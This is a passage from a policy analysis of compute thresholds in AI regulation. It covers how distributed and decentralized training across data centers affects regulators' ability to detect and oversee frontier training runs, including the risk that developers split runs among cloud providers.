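| Rule or proposal | Threshold | Location or network test | Result for the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations in total | None | One run, over the threshold in 4 days |
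| Executive Order 14110, models (revoked) | 10^26 operations in total | None | One run, over the threshold in 39 days |
| Executive Order 14110, clusters (revoked) | 10^20 operations per second | One data center, over 100 Gb/s | Two clusters, each 1% too small |
| Commerce Department proposal, clusters (2024) | 10^20 operations per second | Over 300 Gb/s | Probably one cluster, nearly twice the threshold |
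| MIRI's proposed treaty, clusters | 16 H100s | Same place, over 25 Gb/s, or working together | One cluster, 6,250 times the limit |

Some definitions are based on power. The White House's July 2025 order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, which aims to speed up permits, defines a data center project as a facility with more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI. With GB200 racks, each of the example's sites would need 136 megawatts and meet that definition, but three sites of 91 megawatts each would not. A company that wanted faster permits would therefore have a reason to build fewer, larger sites.

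### Does splitting a cluster make it harder to oversee?

Jakub Kryś, Yashvardhan Sharma and Janet Egan argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that policy discussions often confuse the two. In distributed training, one organization coordinates accelerators at several distant sites. In decentralised training, a community contributes the accelerators and nobody controls the whole run. The example is distributed training, and so was OpenAI's training of GPT-4.5.

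Kryś and colleagues warn that developers could make oversight harder through "compute structuring", which means dividing a training run among cloud providers so that none of them sees its full size. Providers could look for signs of this in their customers' network traffic, but they would have to share information with one another. Kryś and colleagues find that work on customer checks and workload monitoring is moving too slowly to deal with the risk.

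*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls it an "increasingly fragile" assumption that frontier training takes place in large, identifiable data centers. It warns that governments could lose the ability to physically detect frontier runs within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. It also cites Mueller's more sceptical view that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would take an unrealistic degree of control over computing in general.

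*The Closing Window* (2026) considers how governments might respond if developers could train dangerous models on clusters too small to need monitoring. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the size at which monitoring starts, or ask internet providers and intelligence agencies to look for distributed runs. Lower limits would make monitoring more intrusive, and capable developers might evade checks on network traffic.

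These concerns apply less to the companies building scale-across networks, because each of their sites is a large industrial project. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that Microsoft alone had signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers. The example's link would need 348 fiber pairs and 22,222 optical modules, and would have about 45 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable that Epoch AI puts at 200 terabits per second. Suppliers, landowners and permitting offices would know about parts of such a project.

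Satellite images can show two data centers, and permits can show a cable between them, without revealing whether they are training one model or two. For large companies, the problem is therefore mostly working out which sites are working on the same job. A regulator that can require reports could largely solve this by asking each company for the largest number of accelerators it has used, or plans to use, on one job and where they are. Auditors could check the answer against the job's records, since the training software has to keep track of every participating accelerator.

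Splitting training across sites also does not reduce the computing a model needs. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to keep their lead, because they can adopt any improvement in distributed training themselves. They conclude that export controls on chips will remain relevant.

### Training over the ordinary internet

Volunteers and small companies that train over the internet with methods such as DiLoCo don't need dedicated fiber that anyone could notice, but their runs are still small. The six-operations formula gives about 4.8 × 10^23 operations for Covenant-72B, a twentieth of the EU's threshold. But the run would have needed monitoring under MIRI's treaty, and each participant's eight B200 GPUs, equal to about 18 H100s, would have exceeded the treaty's limit for a cluster.

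Epoch AI estimates that decentralized training is growing about 20-fold a year. One more year of growth at that rate after Covenant-72B would bring the largest decentralized run close to 10^25 operations. That would matter for a fixed legal threshold even if the run were far behind those of the leading companies. Epoch AI thinks decentralized developers are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

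A training run with no central operator would be hard to stop. If some machines in a fully peer-to-peer network drop out, the rest can reorganize and continue, so closing one site would not end the run. Kryś and colleagues knew of no training system that was fully decentralized as of July 2025, though some developers were aiming for it. Regulators can still reach the organizations that coordinate today's runs.
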